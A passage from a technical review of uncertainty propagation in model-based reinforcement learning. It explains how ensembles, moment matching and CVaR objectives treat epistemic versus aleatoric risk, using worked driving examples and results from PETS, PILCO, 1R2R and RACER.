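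A simulation reproduces this only if each rollout keeps the same θ throughout. If the engineer draws a new θ at every step, the drifts partly cancel, as the noise does, and their sum has a variance of only 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

| Simulation | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | CVaR at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One θ for each rollout | 4 | 1.8 | 4.97 |
| A new θ at every step | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.92 |
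| Noise alone, with θ = 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.77 |

Uncertainty about θ should add 2.20 minutes to the CVaR, but redrawing θ at every step reduces this to 0.15 minutes. A test of single-step predictions cannot detect the mistake, because both simulations give the same distribution for the next state and differ only in whether errors on different steps are correlated.

*SJEPA* (2026), which describes a method for learning dynamics partly as symbolic formulas, gives the same rule of drawing one coherent transition model for each rollout and redrawing only the noise at each step. Redrawing the model as well would add artificial variation over time, as if the laws of motion changed between steps.

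The drift example is a severe case because nothing corrects the delay. If the car makes up half of its existing delay on each stretch, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + θ + noise. The CVaR then settles at 0.83 with one θ per rollout, 0.75 with a new θ at every step and 0.71 with noise alone. Redrawing θ can overstate the uncertainty when a system overcorrects. With a factor of −0.5, the epistemic variance is 0.004 for a constant θ and 0.013 for a redrawn one.

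### The two-loop procedure

The safest way to keep the two uncertainties apart is to simulate them in separate loops:

1. Draw one model from the posterior, or pick one member of the ensemble.
2. Keep that model fixed and run N rollouts from the same starting state, with new noise at every step.
3. Record the total loss of each rollout.
4. Repeat with other models until there are M of them.

The result is a table of losses with M rows and N columns. The variance of the row means is the epistemic part, and the average variance within the rows is the aleatoric part. Depeweg and colleagues use this procedure with their latent-input network, drawing new latent inputs and noise at every step.

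The row means also contain simulation noise, which inflates the epistemic estimate by the aleatoric variance divided by N. In the drift example with N = 10, this adds 0.18 to a true value of 4, which hardly matters. But if more data had narrowed the posterior for θ tenfold, the true epistemic variance would be 0.04 and the estimate about 0.22. Subtracting the average within-row variance divided by N removes this bias.

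The same table gives the CVaR figures defined earlier. In the drift example, with both levels at 0.05, the average CVaR is 2.77, the pooled CVaR is 4.97 and the nested CVaR is 6.89.

Depeweg and colleagues separate the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the cost at each time step, then add up the resulting penalties. To estimate the tail risk of a whole trip, the engineer needs the total loss of each rollout, because per-step figures do not show whether the bad steps occurred in the same rollout.

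They also connect the epistemic part with model bias, the difference between the model's predicted average cost and the real average cost. If the true weights are drawn from the posterior, the expected squared bias equals the epistemic variance. In the drift example, the predicted average delay would typically be wrong by about 2 minutes. When Depeweg and colleagues optimised a policy without a risk penalty for a simulated industrial plant, the gap between its predicted and real costs widened after about 20 steps.

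A rollout should hold constant whatever would stay constant on a real trip, even if it is random. Suppose θ depends on the weather, which changes from day to day but not within a day, and the engineer knows its distribution exactly. All the uncertainty is then aleatoric, and the correct CVaR is still 4.97. A simulation that draws new weather for every stretch would give 2.92. A network that draws a new latent input at every step has the same error unless the state includes the weather.

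The two-loop procedure also assumes that the car follows the same policy whatever it observes about θ on the way. The next section covers a car that learns during the trip and could turn back.

### Keeping or changing the ensemble member

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a widely used method for running rollouts with an ensemble. Their method, probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS), trains five networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. It simulates 20 copies of the current state, which they call particles, under each candidate sequence of actions. They describe two ways to assign networks to particles:

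- **TS1** picks a network at random for every particle at every step.
- **TS∞** assigns a network to each particle at the start and keeps it for the whole rollout.

TS∞ is the two-loop procedure with five models and four rollouts each. Chua and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the true dynamics do not change over time, and they add that it keeps the two uncertainties separable. TS1 redraws θ at every step, so differences between networks cannot compound. They describe it as a soft restriction on how far the particles can spread into separate groups.

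They compared both schemes with three simpler ones on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged robot, the half-cheetah. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scheme. Ensembles of networks that predicted both a mean and a variance did best on every task except the pole swing-up, while more advanced propagation seemed to offer "only minor improvements".

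This result provides little evidence about tail risk. The planner in PETS scores each sequence of actions by its average predicted reward, and in the drift example both schemes predict an average delay of zero. The planner also carries out only the first action before observing the real state and planning again, so errors have less time to build up than in a prediction for a whole trip. An engineer who chooses TS1 for CVaR because of this comparison could lose most of the epistemic part of the tail.

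Changing networks at every step also makes disagreement between the networks harder to measure, because no particle stays with a single network. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a rollout that follows the average prediction, and compares the outputs of all the networks at each state along it. The paper measures aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the predicted noise variances over the ordinary particles.

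Their planner sums the standard deviation of each kind of uncertainty over all steps. In the drift example, the epistemic total is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which happens to equal the standard deviation of the final delay due to θ. The aleatoric total is 20 × 0.3 = 6, but noise gives the final delay a standard deviation of only 1.34. The planner multiplies each total by its own weight, so summing this way need not harm its decisions. But the totals are not estimates of the uncertainty about the final outcome, and their ratio does not show which kind dominates.

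### Moment matching and the shape of the tail

An alternative to simulating particles is to track only the mean and variance of the state. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, whose name stands for "probabilistic inference for learning control". Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give a fuller account of how it makes predictions:

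1. Describe the current state and action by a normal distribution.
2. Compute the mean and variance of the next state, averaging over both the uncertain state and all the functions that the Gaussian process considers plausible.
3. Replace the true distribution of the next state, which is generally not normal, with a normal one that has this mean and variance.
4. Use that normal distribution as the starting point for the next step.

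The replacement in step 3 is known as moment matching. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) writes the variance as a sum of two terms, where f is the unknown dynamics function:

Var(x(t+1)) = Var over x(t) of E_f[f(x(t))] + average over x(t) of Var_f[f(x(t))]

The first term is the uncertainty about the state, carried through the average model. The second term is the uncertainty about the model, which the formula adds again at every step. In the drift example, with the noise included, the variance grows by 0.01 + 0.09 at each step and reaches 2.0 after 20 steps. This gives a CVaR of 2.92, the same as when θ is redrawn.

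Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that PILCO can underestimate model uncertainty because it treats that uncertainty as noise that is uncorrelated over time. They add that moment matching is typically a conservative approximation. These two effects work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel. In the drift example, every distribution is already normal, so moment matching does not offset the underestimate.

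They had good practical reasons for the approach. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a simulated pole on a cart in about 95 per cent of runs, after 15 to 20 seconds of data. A faster method, which approximates the dynamics with a straight line around the mean, succeeded in about 83 per cent, largely because it underestimated the variance. When they removed the model uncertainty and kept only the average function, learning never succeeded. Accounting for model uncertainty, even imperfectly, was therefore much better for learning a controller than ignoring it.

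Replacing the distribution with a normal one can make tail-risk estimates too high or too low. Suppose a car steers around a rock, passing an average of 2 metres to the left of its centre in half the rollouts and 2 metres to the right in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on each side. If the rock extends half a metre either side of its centre, the car almost never hits it. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance is centred on the rock and gives a crash probability of about 20 per cent.

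In another situation, the car stays near the centre of its lane in 99 per cent of rollouts but skids 10 metres to one side in the other 1 per cent, going over a cliff 8 metres away. The matching normal distribution has a mean of 0.1 metres and a standard deviation of 1.04 metres, which puts the cliff more than seven standard deviations from the mean. With a loss of 100 for going over, the correct CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 20, but the normal approximation gives practically zero.

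Moment matching repeats this replacement at every step, so it also changes where later predictions start. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen describe a pendulum that can swing up either way, so its angle ends near 0 or near 2π. The pendulum is upright at both angles, but the moment-matched normal distribution is centred on π, where the pendulum hangs straight down.

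Their method, Deep PILCO, uses a dropout network instead of a Gaussian process. Each particle keeps one dropout mask throughout the rollout so that model errors stay correlated over time. But after every step, the method fits a normal distribution to all the particles and draws new ones from it, which breaks the connection between a particle's position and its model. In the drift example, a particle with a large θ would no longer start the next stretch with the large delay that its θ had caused. With many particles, the variance after 20 stretches would be about 2.0 instead of 5.8.

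Gal and colleagues also tried passing the particles on unchanged. The predicted distribution then matched the real one, including its separate groups of trajectories, but they could not train a good controller from it. The normal fit helped because it penalized policies that split the trajectories into groups, which is often a sign that the controller is about to lose control. Deisenroth and colleagues found that PILCO learned policies that kept the trajectories together, which made the normal approximation more accurate. An engineer could therefore use moment matching to find a policy, then use rollouts with unchanged particles to measure its tail risk.

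*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) still uses this approximation. It combines an ensemble's predictions into one normal distribution for the next state, instead of sampling members during planning. Disagreement between members widens this distribution, which is correct for a single step. Over many steps, though, a planner that uses it as an ordinary transition model treats the disagreement as new noise at each step.

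### When rollouts leave the data

Small errors can also take a rollout to states where the model has no data. Suppose a real car is 10 centimetres from the centre of its lane, and this distance grows by 10 per cent at every step. A model that predicts no growth is wrong by only 1 centimetre after the first step. After 20 steps, the real car is 67 centimetres off centre, while the simulated car is still 10 centimetres off.

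Deisenroth and colleagues note that long-term predictions from a single deterministic model often leave the range of the training data. The predictions then become essentially arbitrary, but the model's output still includes no uncertainty. An ensemble can also fail to reveal this problem if its members share an error. Using the same member throughout a rollout does not help, because every rollout still contains that error.

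Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter. Rigter points out that a policy optimised in a learned model tends to exploit regions that the data do not cover, where the model is inaccurate. The rollouts that look best may therefore depend most on the model's errors.

The predicted noise is also unreliable outside the training data. Chua and colleagues found that a network's variance output sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity in those regions, because nothing in training constrained it. They improved the results by limiting the variance to the range seen in training. These limits prevent absurd values, but they also rule out noise greater than any in the training data, which an unfamiliar icy bend could produce.

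Ensemble spread can be too small even before a rollout begins to drift. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles for a robot's dynamics at one step and at 100 steps. At one step, starting from the true state, no ensemble had enough spread to account for its error, though independently trained members came closest. In the original developers' released network, the error was 8.3 times the disagreement, and the predicted range contained the true value only 16 per cent of the time.

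Correct propagation cannot restore spread that was missing at the start. If an ensemble in the drift example understated the standard deviation of θ by a factor of 8.3, holding each member fixed would give a CVaR of 2.81, barely above the 2.77 from noise alone and well short of the correct 4.97.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports the opposite problem in PETS-style rollouts from an ensemble trained on a one-dimensional random walk. As model errors accumulated, the rollouts consistently overestimated the randomness of the environment. The findings appear to conflict because the rollouts are meant to represent different things. If the goal is to imitate the environment's own noise, any spread due to ignorance is an error. By that standard, variances of 5.8 and 2.0 in the drift example are both too large, because the environment's noise accounts for only 1.8.

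*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes Infoprop, a method that removes the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It treats a model's prediction as a signal from the environment sent through a noisy channel, where the noise is uncertainty about the model's parameters. It uses the predictions of several ensemble members to estimate the state that the real environment would have produced, and it tracks the remaining uncertainty in that estimate.

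This can produce better training data for a policy, but the rollouts reflect only part of the risk. An ideal version applied to the drift example would give a CVaR of 2.77. If the true θ were 0.1, the average delay would be 2 minutes and the correct CVaR would be 4.77. A risk estimate must therefore include the uncertainty that Infoprop removes.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop, restricts rollouts to states where the model is sufficiently certain, and limits the total information each rollout may lose. To estimate tail risk, the engineer then has to decide what loss to assign to rollouts that stop early. Suppose that out of 1,000 rollouts, 910 end safely, 10 crash (at a loss of 100) and 80 stop because the model is too uncertain. At τ = 0.05, the CVaR is about 22 if the engineer discards the 80, and 100 if the engineer counts them as crashes. Reporting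 both figures is more honest than choosing one without saying so.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring how prediction intervals, ensemble disagreement and predicted safety costs change with rollout depth. It also suggests that when a system's uncertainty exceeds the tested range, the system should observe the real state again, plan over a shorter horizon or switch to a fallback. A car on the pass, for example, might slow down before the bend instead of relying on a 20-step prediction through it.

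### Noise that depends on an uncertain state

In the drift example, the noise was the same everywhere, so the two variances added. In many real systems, the amount of noise depends on the state, which is itself uncertain. Vlastelica and colleagues built this into one of their test tasks, where a half-cheetah's actions became noisy only when it ran faster than a set speed.

Suppose a car has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 below a certain speed and 1.0 above it, and all five networks in an ensemble have learned this correctly. Four networks predict that the car will be below that speed on the tenth stretch, and one predicts that it will be above. The average predicted noise variance is (4 × 0.09 + 1)/5 ≈ 0.27, and the usual variance split counts all of it as aleatoric.

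Yet data on how the car accelerates would show which speed is right, and the variance would become either 0.09 or 1. Part of the supposedly irreducible noise is therefore due to ignorance. Averaging also hides how much the risk of that stretch varies between members: its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 0.62 under four of them and 2.06 under the fifth. If one member is fixed in each rollout, the engineer can see this difference by comparing the rows of the loss table.

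### World models with a single random code

Many world models that learn from camera images compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and predict a probability distribution for the next code instead of predicting the next image directly. A rollout repeatedly samples the next code from this distribution, and a decoder can turn the sampled codes into images or predicted losses.

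The random code can represent several kinds of uncertainty at once. It may vary because a lorry could turn either way, because the camera cannot see round the bend, or because the network had too few training examples to learn what usually happens there. With a single network, 1,000 rollouts sample all of these together, and without an outer loop we cannot tell which part more data would remove. Depeweg and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by giving the network's weights a distribution separate from that of the latent inputs.

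A single network is enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if one of them is known to be zero. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) uses a generative model to draw several samples of the next state of a physical system described by partial differential equations. The equations are deterministic and the simulation grid is fine enough that aleatoric uncertainty can be treated as zero, so the standard deviation of the samples serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method accepts only predicted states whose standard deviation is below a chosen limit and bases its next predictions on those.

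The same reading would be wrong for the pass, where ice forms at random. A large spread there might be a reason to fit winter tyres, collect more data, or do both. Training several world models and using a single one throughout each rollout would restore the outer loop, but it would take several times the computation. Separately trained models may use different codes for the same scene, so the engineer should compare their predicted losses rather than their codes.

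### How many models and how many rollouts

At τ = 0.05, a simulation of 1,000 rollouts leaves only 50 in the tail. How accurate the CVaR is also depends on how many models those rollouts come from. For the drift example, with models drawn independently from the correct posterior, the standard error of the pooled CVaR is roughly:

| Models | Rollouts per model | Standard error of the pooled CVaR, in minutes |
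|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 200 | More than 1 |

For a fixed number of rollouts, the pooled CVaR is most accurate when each rollout uses a new model. But the engineer then cannot separate the two uncertainties, because that requires at least two rollouts per model, and preferably many more. With only five models, the pooled estimate also tends to be too low, because of the inequality that puts the average CVaR below the pooled one.

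Extra rollouts cannot compensate for too few models. A million rollouts from five networks still use only five estimates of θ, and the worst of the five represents the worst 20 per cent of models, as the last section showed. Each extra ensemble member requires another round of training. A Bayesian or dropout network can supply any number of models without further training, but those models may come from a poor approximation to the posterior.

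The nested CVaR needs the most simulation because it takes a tail twice. With both levels at 0.05, a simulation of 100 models with 1,000 rollouts each uses 100,000 rollouts, but the estimate averages only the worst 50 rollouts from each of the five worst models, or 250 in total. The simulation can also miss rare crashes. If a crash has a probability of 0.1 per cent and a loss of 100, and all other losses are zero, a model's correct CVaR is 2, but 1,000 rollouts have a 37 per cent chance of including no crash and giving an estimate of zero.

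Planners that act in real time cannot run this many rollouts. In one test, Chua and colleagues compared 2,500 candidate action sequences for each decision, which takes 50,000 rollouts with 20 particles per candidate and would take 2.5 million with 1,000. They note that a robot may have only 50 milliseconds to decide. Twenty particles are reasonable for estimating an average reward, but at τ = 0.05 the tail contains only one of them. It is more practical to plan with few rollouts and run the full two-loop simulation offline on the finished policy.

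## Choosing a policy under both kinds of risk

The two-loop simulation scores one finished policy. Finding a policy means comparing a huge number of candidates, which requires an objective that an algorithm can compute quickly and improve step by step. Researchers have tried penalising the two uncertainties separately, applying one CVaR to both, applying a tail-risk measure only across models, and penalising aleatoric uncertainty while rewarding epistemic uncertainty. CVaR is the hardest of these to optimise because the CVaR of a whole trip does not break down into separate decisions.

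### A separate penalty for each uncertainty

Depeweg and colleagues avoid that difficulty by penalising the spread of the cost at each time step. Their policy minimises

E[C] + Σ over t of √(β² × epistemic variance of c_t + γ² × aleatoric variance of c_t)

Here c_t is the cost at step t and C is the total cost. The weight β sets the penalty on epistemic uncertainty, and γ sets the penalty on aleatoric uncertainty. If β and γ are equal, the penalty for each step is their shared value times the standard deviation of that step's cost. The policy is a neural network, and gradient descent trains it through the simulated rollouts.

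Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on data from a system already running under a fairly repetitive policy, which left most states unexplored. On the simulated industrial plant, the policy trained with no penalty had a high real cost and showed the gap noted earlier between predicted and real costs. Raising β narrowed the gap but eventually raised the average cost. Any penalty on noise made the trade-offs worse, so γ = 0 was best. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came with γ = 7.5. They attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects the average cost in the noisy regions.

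The plant and the turbine needed opposite settings, so γ has no safe default. The researchers found the best setting by running each policy on the true simulator, which an engineer with only a fixed data set cannot do.

The weights are also hard to interpret over a whole trip, because summing the penalty over steps ignores that noise partly cancels. In the example of the 20 stretches with an unknown drift, let c_t be the delay added on stretch t. Penalising noise alone (β = 0, γ = 1) gives a total penalty of 6. Setting β to 1 as well raises it only to 6.3, although uncertainty about the drift nearly doubles the standard deviation of the final delay. Equal weights therefore make the policy mostly averse to noise. Depeweg and colleagues defend the sum as the stricter criterion, because low risk at every step guarantees low total risk.

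The standard deviation is also a poor substitute for a tail measure when the bad outcome is a crash. At τ = 0.05, the CVaR of normally distributed losses is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. For a crash with a loss of 100 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, this formula gives 6.6, while the actual CVaR is 2. If the probability is 5 per cent, the formula gives 50, while the actual CVaR is 100.

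### Why the tail of a whole trip is hard to plan for

Planners usually work backwards, using dynamic programming. They find the best action in the last state, use its value to find the best action in the state before, and continue to the start. This works for the mean because the best action in a state does not depend on how the car got there, but with CVaR the best action can depend on that history.

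Suppose a car can take a detour, which always causes a delay of 53 minutes, or try a mountain pass, which is icy with probability 0.5. If the pass is clear, the delay is 10 minutes. If it is icy, the car can wait for a gritting lorry, for a total delay of 60 minutes, or drive on, for a delay of 0 or 100 minutes with equal probability. Let τ be 0.5, so that CVaR is the mean delay over the worst half of outcomes.

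| Plan | Possible delays | CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 53 | 53 |
| Pass, drive on if icy | 100 (25%), 10 (50%), 0 (25%) | 55 |
| Pass, wait if icy | 60 (50%), 10 (50%) | 60 |

Before departure, driving on looks better than waiting, because the delay of 100 occurs in only half of the worst half of trips. Once the car is on the ice, driving on causes a delay of 100 in all of the worst half of outcomes, so waiting looks better. The car would abandon its plan without having learned anything unexpected, which is called time inconsistency. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) note in *RACER* that the best policy for CVaR therefore depends on the rewards collected so far as well as on the current state.

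One remedy is to add information to the state. Chow and colleagues added the tail level itself, which changes as an imaginary adversary spends its budget. As Rigter and colleagues describe the method, the value of state s at level y follows a recursion, written here for costs:

V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ T(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, y ξ(s′)) }

T gives the transition probabilities. The adversary multiplies each of them by a factor ξ(s′) of at most 1/y, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. The recursion gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, but it can fail when used to choose a policy, as in the icy pass example.

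The adversary does best by raising the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.833, which makes the tail level on the ice 0.833 too. At that level, driving on has a CVaR of 60, the same as waiting. The car would drive on if the adversary made ice more likely than this, and wait if it made ice less likely. The value of the pass is therefore 0.833 × 60 + 0.167 × 10 = 51.7. This is below 53, so the recursion selects the pass, even though no real plan for the pass has a CVaR below 55.

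The error arises because, in the recursion, the car chooses its action on the ice after seeing how much of the budget the adversary has spent. A real car doesn't have this information, and its CVaR is the worst case for a plan that is already fixed. A finer grid of tail levels would not remove the error, because the calculation above uses the exact level.

Adding the loss so far to the state does work. With the threshold v fixed, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev leaves only the expected excess of the total loss over v to minimise. That is an ordinary expectation, so a planner that tracks the loss so far can work backwards as usual. It then repeats the calculation for other values of v and keeps the best result. For the icy pass, the best value is 55 at v = 10, 60 at v = 30, and 53, the correct optimum, at v = 53. The planner therefore has to search the whole range of v and not stop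 at the first minimum.

### A car that learns on the way

The car's belief about the model also changes as it drives. In the two-model road example, the car assigns probability 0.9 to a safe model, with a crash probability of 0.01, and 0.1 to a dangerous model, with a crash probability of 0.20. Suppose that a harmless skid on the way up has a probability of 0.05 under the safe model and 0.8 under the dangerous one, and that turning back costs 10. A car that always continues has a pooled CVaR of 58 at τ = 0.05, as before, and a mean loss of 2.9. Turning back after a skid reduces the pooled CVaR to 32.6 and the mean loss to 2.5.

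To find such a policy, a planner has to treat the belief over models as part of the state, which makes the problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Rigter and colleagues optimise the CVaR of the total return in this MDP. They proved that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can change both the belief over models and the transition probabilities within each model. Together, these changes can multiply the joint probability of any model and path by at most 1/τ.

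On the original two-model road, where the car cannot turn back, that limit is 20. The adversary raises the belief in the dangerous model from 0.10 to 0.43 and the crash probability under it from 0.20 to 0.92. Each increases four- to fivefold, and together the increases use the whole budget. One objective therefore covers both uncertainties, so nobody has to choose how to divide the caution between them.

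Rigter and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and the adversary and search it with Monte Carlo tree search. The search tree alternates between the agent's actions, the adversary's changes to the probabilities, and random outcomes. Because the adversary has infinitely many options at each turn, the algorithm adds them gradually, using a statistical model of the results so far to pick promising ones.

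In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and makes up to six bets without knowing its chance of winning, which averages 91 per cent under the prior. The results below are average losses over 2,000 games, with gains shown as negative losses.

| Planner and the tail it optimises | Loss in worst 3% | Loss in worst 20% | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive CVaR, 3% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
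| CVaR under the average model, 3% | 10.0 | −0.5 | −5.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive CVaR, 20% | 10.0 | −10.1 | −36.8 |
| CVaR under the average model, 20% | 10.0 | −9.3 | −29.9 |
| Bayes-adaptive mean | 10.0 | −7.1 | −49.4 |

The planner that replaced the prior with its average lost everything in the worst 3 per cent of games, even though it was optimising for that tail. If the chance of winning is always 91 per cent, the probability of six losses in a row is below one in a million. It is 1.9 per cent under the prior, which allows for a game that is nearly always lost. At the 20 per cent level, the difference between the two CVaR planners is smaller than its standard error.

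At the 3 per cent level, the Bayes-adaptive planner reduced its risk by betting very little. CVaR depends only on the tail, so several policies may share the best CVaR but have very different expected values. For a known MDP, Rigter proposes choosing the policy with the best expected value among those with the best CVaR.

In the other test, a car navigated four types of road with unknown travel times. The loss was 80 minus the return, which equals the travel time if the car arrives. The planner set to the 20 per cent tail had a CVaR of 52.2, compared with 58.5 for the planner that optimised the mean, but the latter had a lower mean loss (29.8 against 41.7). At the 3 per cent level, a policy trained by gradient descent had a slightly lower CVaR than the tree search (56.1 against 56.5), but it took about ten hours to train, while the tree search took about four minutes per trip.

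The game's solution is not always the policy with the best CVaR, although Rigter and colleagues state that it is, extending the result of Chow and colleagues. As in that earlier work, their agent sees the remaining budget when it acts, and a Bayes-adaptive problem with a single possible model is an ordinary MDP, so the icy pass is a counterexample here too. Their measured results come from simulated games and trips, so they do not depend on the claim. In practice, the search grows exponentially, and the algorithm has to compute the posterior at every node, which rules out complex priors.

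### One risk measure at every step

The other remedy for time inconsistency is to apply CVaR at every step to the value of the next state. Dynamic programming then works, because the planner re-evaluates the risk in the same way wherever it is. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use this approach for offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm has a fixed data set and cannot collect more. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and then generates short rollouts from states in the data:

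1. In the current state, the policy picks an action.
2. The ensemble, with its members pooled, supplies a set of candidate next states.
3. The algorithm ranks the candidates by their estimated value and draws the next state from the worst fraction of them.
4. The resulting transition joins the training data for the policy and the value estimates.

During training, the next state is thus always one of the bad candidates. Some candidates are very bad when an action's outcome is noisy, or when the action is unfamiliar and the models disagree about it. Rigter and colleagues show that when predictions are normally distributed, the penalty is proportional to √(σ_E² + σ_A²), where σ_E is the disagreement between models and σ_A is the noise. The same mechanism therefore keeps the policy close to the data and away from risky actions, which earlier methods did with separate techniques.

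They tested 1R2R on a currency-exchange problem and an HIV-treatment simulator, both with random outcomes. Here the loss is 100 minus their normalised score.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 36.0 | 21.2 | 46.1 | 26.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 68.6 | 0.3 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 38.7 | 19.9 | 52.7 | 35.7 |
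| CODAC, risk-averse, no dynamics model | 32.4 | 26.0 | 73.3 | 40.1 |
| RAMBO, robust to model error only | 71.3 | 0.4 | 47.5 | 26.7 |

In currency exchange, the risk comes from the random exchange rate, so a single model does almost as well as the ensemble. The robot tasks in the same paper are deterministic, but removing either the ensemble or the risk aversion still made training unstable on some data sets. This supports the claim that aversion to disagreement among the ensemble's models keeps the policy near the data.

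1R2R does not always perform best. Rigter and colleagues report that it has the best CVaR on data from medium-quality policies in their noisy robot tasks. But in their detailed results, a simple method that imitates the data had a loss of 51.8 on the walking robot with strong noise, against 80.6 for 1R2R. When the data mixed medium and expert policies, the figures for the same robot were 39.8 and 89.2. Rigter and colleagues also tuned the rollout length and risk level of every version of 1R2R by running it in the real environment, which a user with only fixed data could not do.

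The larger problem is that applying CVaR at every step does not give the CVaR of the trip. On the 20 stretches with an unknown drift, applying CVaR at τ = 0.05 to each stretch gives 20 × 2.063 × √0.10 = 13.0 minutes, while the correct figure for the trip is 4.97 minutes. Applying CVaR stepwise amounts to assuming a 1-in-20 bad outcome on every stretch, so the overestimate grows with the number of stretches.

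The stepwise measure also gives too much weight to noise and too little to uncertainty about the drift. With noise alone, the stepwise figure would be 12.4, so not knowing the drift adds only 0.7 minutes. In the CVaR of the whole trip, it adds 2.2 out of 4.97. The stepwise measure treats the model as redrawn on every stretch, so it misses an error that persists from one stretch to the next.

The stepwise measure can also be less cautious than the CVaR of the whole trip. Suppose each of the 20 stretches has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash, a crash causes a loss of 100, and there are no other losses. The chance of a crash over the whole trip is about 2 per cent, so the trip's CVaR is 39.6. The adversary can raise the crash probability at each step only to 2 per cent, which gives a stepwise CVaR of 33.2. An engineer therefore can't treat a stepwise figure as an upper bound on the trip's risk.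 Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to evaluate performance on the stepwise objective, and they use the CVaR of the total return for their comparisons.

### Learning to drive fast without many crashes

Stachowicz and Levine apply CVaR in RACER, a method for training an agent from its own driving without a dynamics model. An ensemble of networks predicts the distribution of the future return for each action, and the policy is trained to improve the CVaR of the pooled distribution over its worst 10 per cent. If only one member predicts very low returns, those predictions stay in the tail of the pooled distribution, whereas averaging the members' CVaRs would reduce their influence. In one recorded failure in simulation, only one member had predicted the danger before the car rolled over.

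RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when doing so improves the CVaR. Training pushes the ensemble's predictions for speeds above the limit towards greater uncertainty, so that the ensemble is not confident about speeds the car has never tried. As with the planner of Zhang and colleagues, the car becomes less cautious as it learns.

In simulation, each agent drove for 250,000 steps, on flat or bumpy ground:

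| Agent | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, risk-neutral | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Using CVaR over outcomes together with the speed limit more than halved the rollovers, and accounting for epistemic uncertainty removed about 40 per cent of the rest. The cautious agents were also at least as fast in the end. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that failures distort a risk-neutral agent's value estimates, so fewer failures make learning easier. When CVaR covered only the worst 5 per cent or less, speed fell sharply and more caution no longer helped.

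On a physical one-tenth-scale car, RACER crashed twice in training, never above 2 metres per second. The standard method crashed four times, twice above that speed. RACER's laps were faster, taking 5.2 seconds rather than 5.9. With so few crashes, this test mainly shows that the method can run on a physical car. The simulations are better evidence that it reduces failures.

RACER uses the same tail level in every state, so on the icy pass it would wait, regardless of which plan looked best at the start. It needs a set of actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly, and it does not eliminate failures. Stachowicz and Levine say full-scale autonomous driving would need a true safety constraint, which their method is not meant to provide.

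Stachowicz and Levine did not test a nested CVaR like the one in SENTINEL, so their results do not show whether pooling or nesting works better.

### A tail over models only

For a policy that will run thousands of times, a planner can apply the tail-risk measure only to uncertainty about the model. Lin and colleagues' Bayesian risk MDPs do this at each stage and update the posterior as data arrive.

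Whether it is reasonable to apply CVaR stage by stage depends on how the unknowns are related. For the 20 stretches, ignoring any learning on the way, the stagewise CVaR at κ = 0.05 is 20 × 2.063 × 0.1 = 4.13 minutes. If all the stretches share one unknown drift, this is exactly the CVaR of the mean delay for the trip, because a bad drift delays every stretch. If each stretch has its own independent drift, the drifts partly cancel and the correct figure is 0.92 minutes.

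*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* examines which risk measures allow ordinary dynamic programming when they are applied once to the expected return across models. It considers both a model drawn once at the start and a model redrawn at every step. When the model is drawn only once, even the plain average does not allow ordinary dynamic programming.

One example in the paper is a two-state process that can be read as a traffic jam. Each step in the jam costs 1, and the jam persists with an unknown probability X, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each later cost counts half as much as the one before. The expected total cost is 2 log 2, or 1.386, if X stays fixed, and 1.333 if X is redrawn at every step. The one-step equation used in dynamic programming averages over X afresh at each step, so it ignores that X is probably high if the jam has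 already lasted. Adding the belief about X to the state, as Bayes-adaptive planning does, makes the equation correct again for the mean.

The main theorem covers risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes and never improve when an outcome gets worse. Among these, the complete list of measures that work is short:

| Measure across models | One model for the whole trip | A new model at every step |
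|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Works | Works |
| Best case | Works | Works |
| Mean | Fails | Works |
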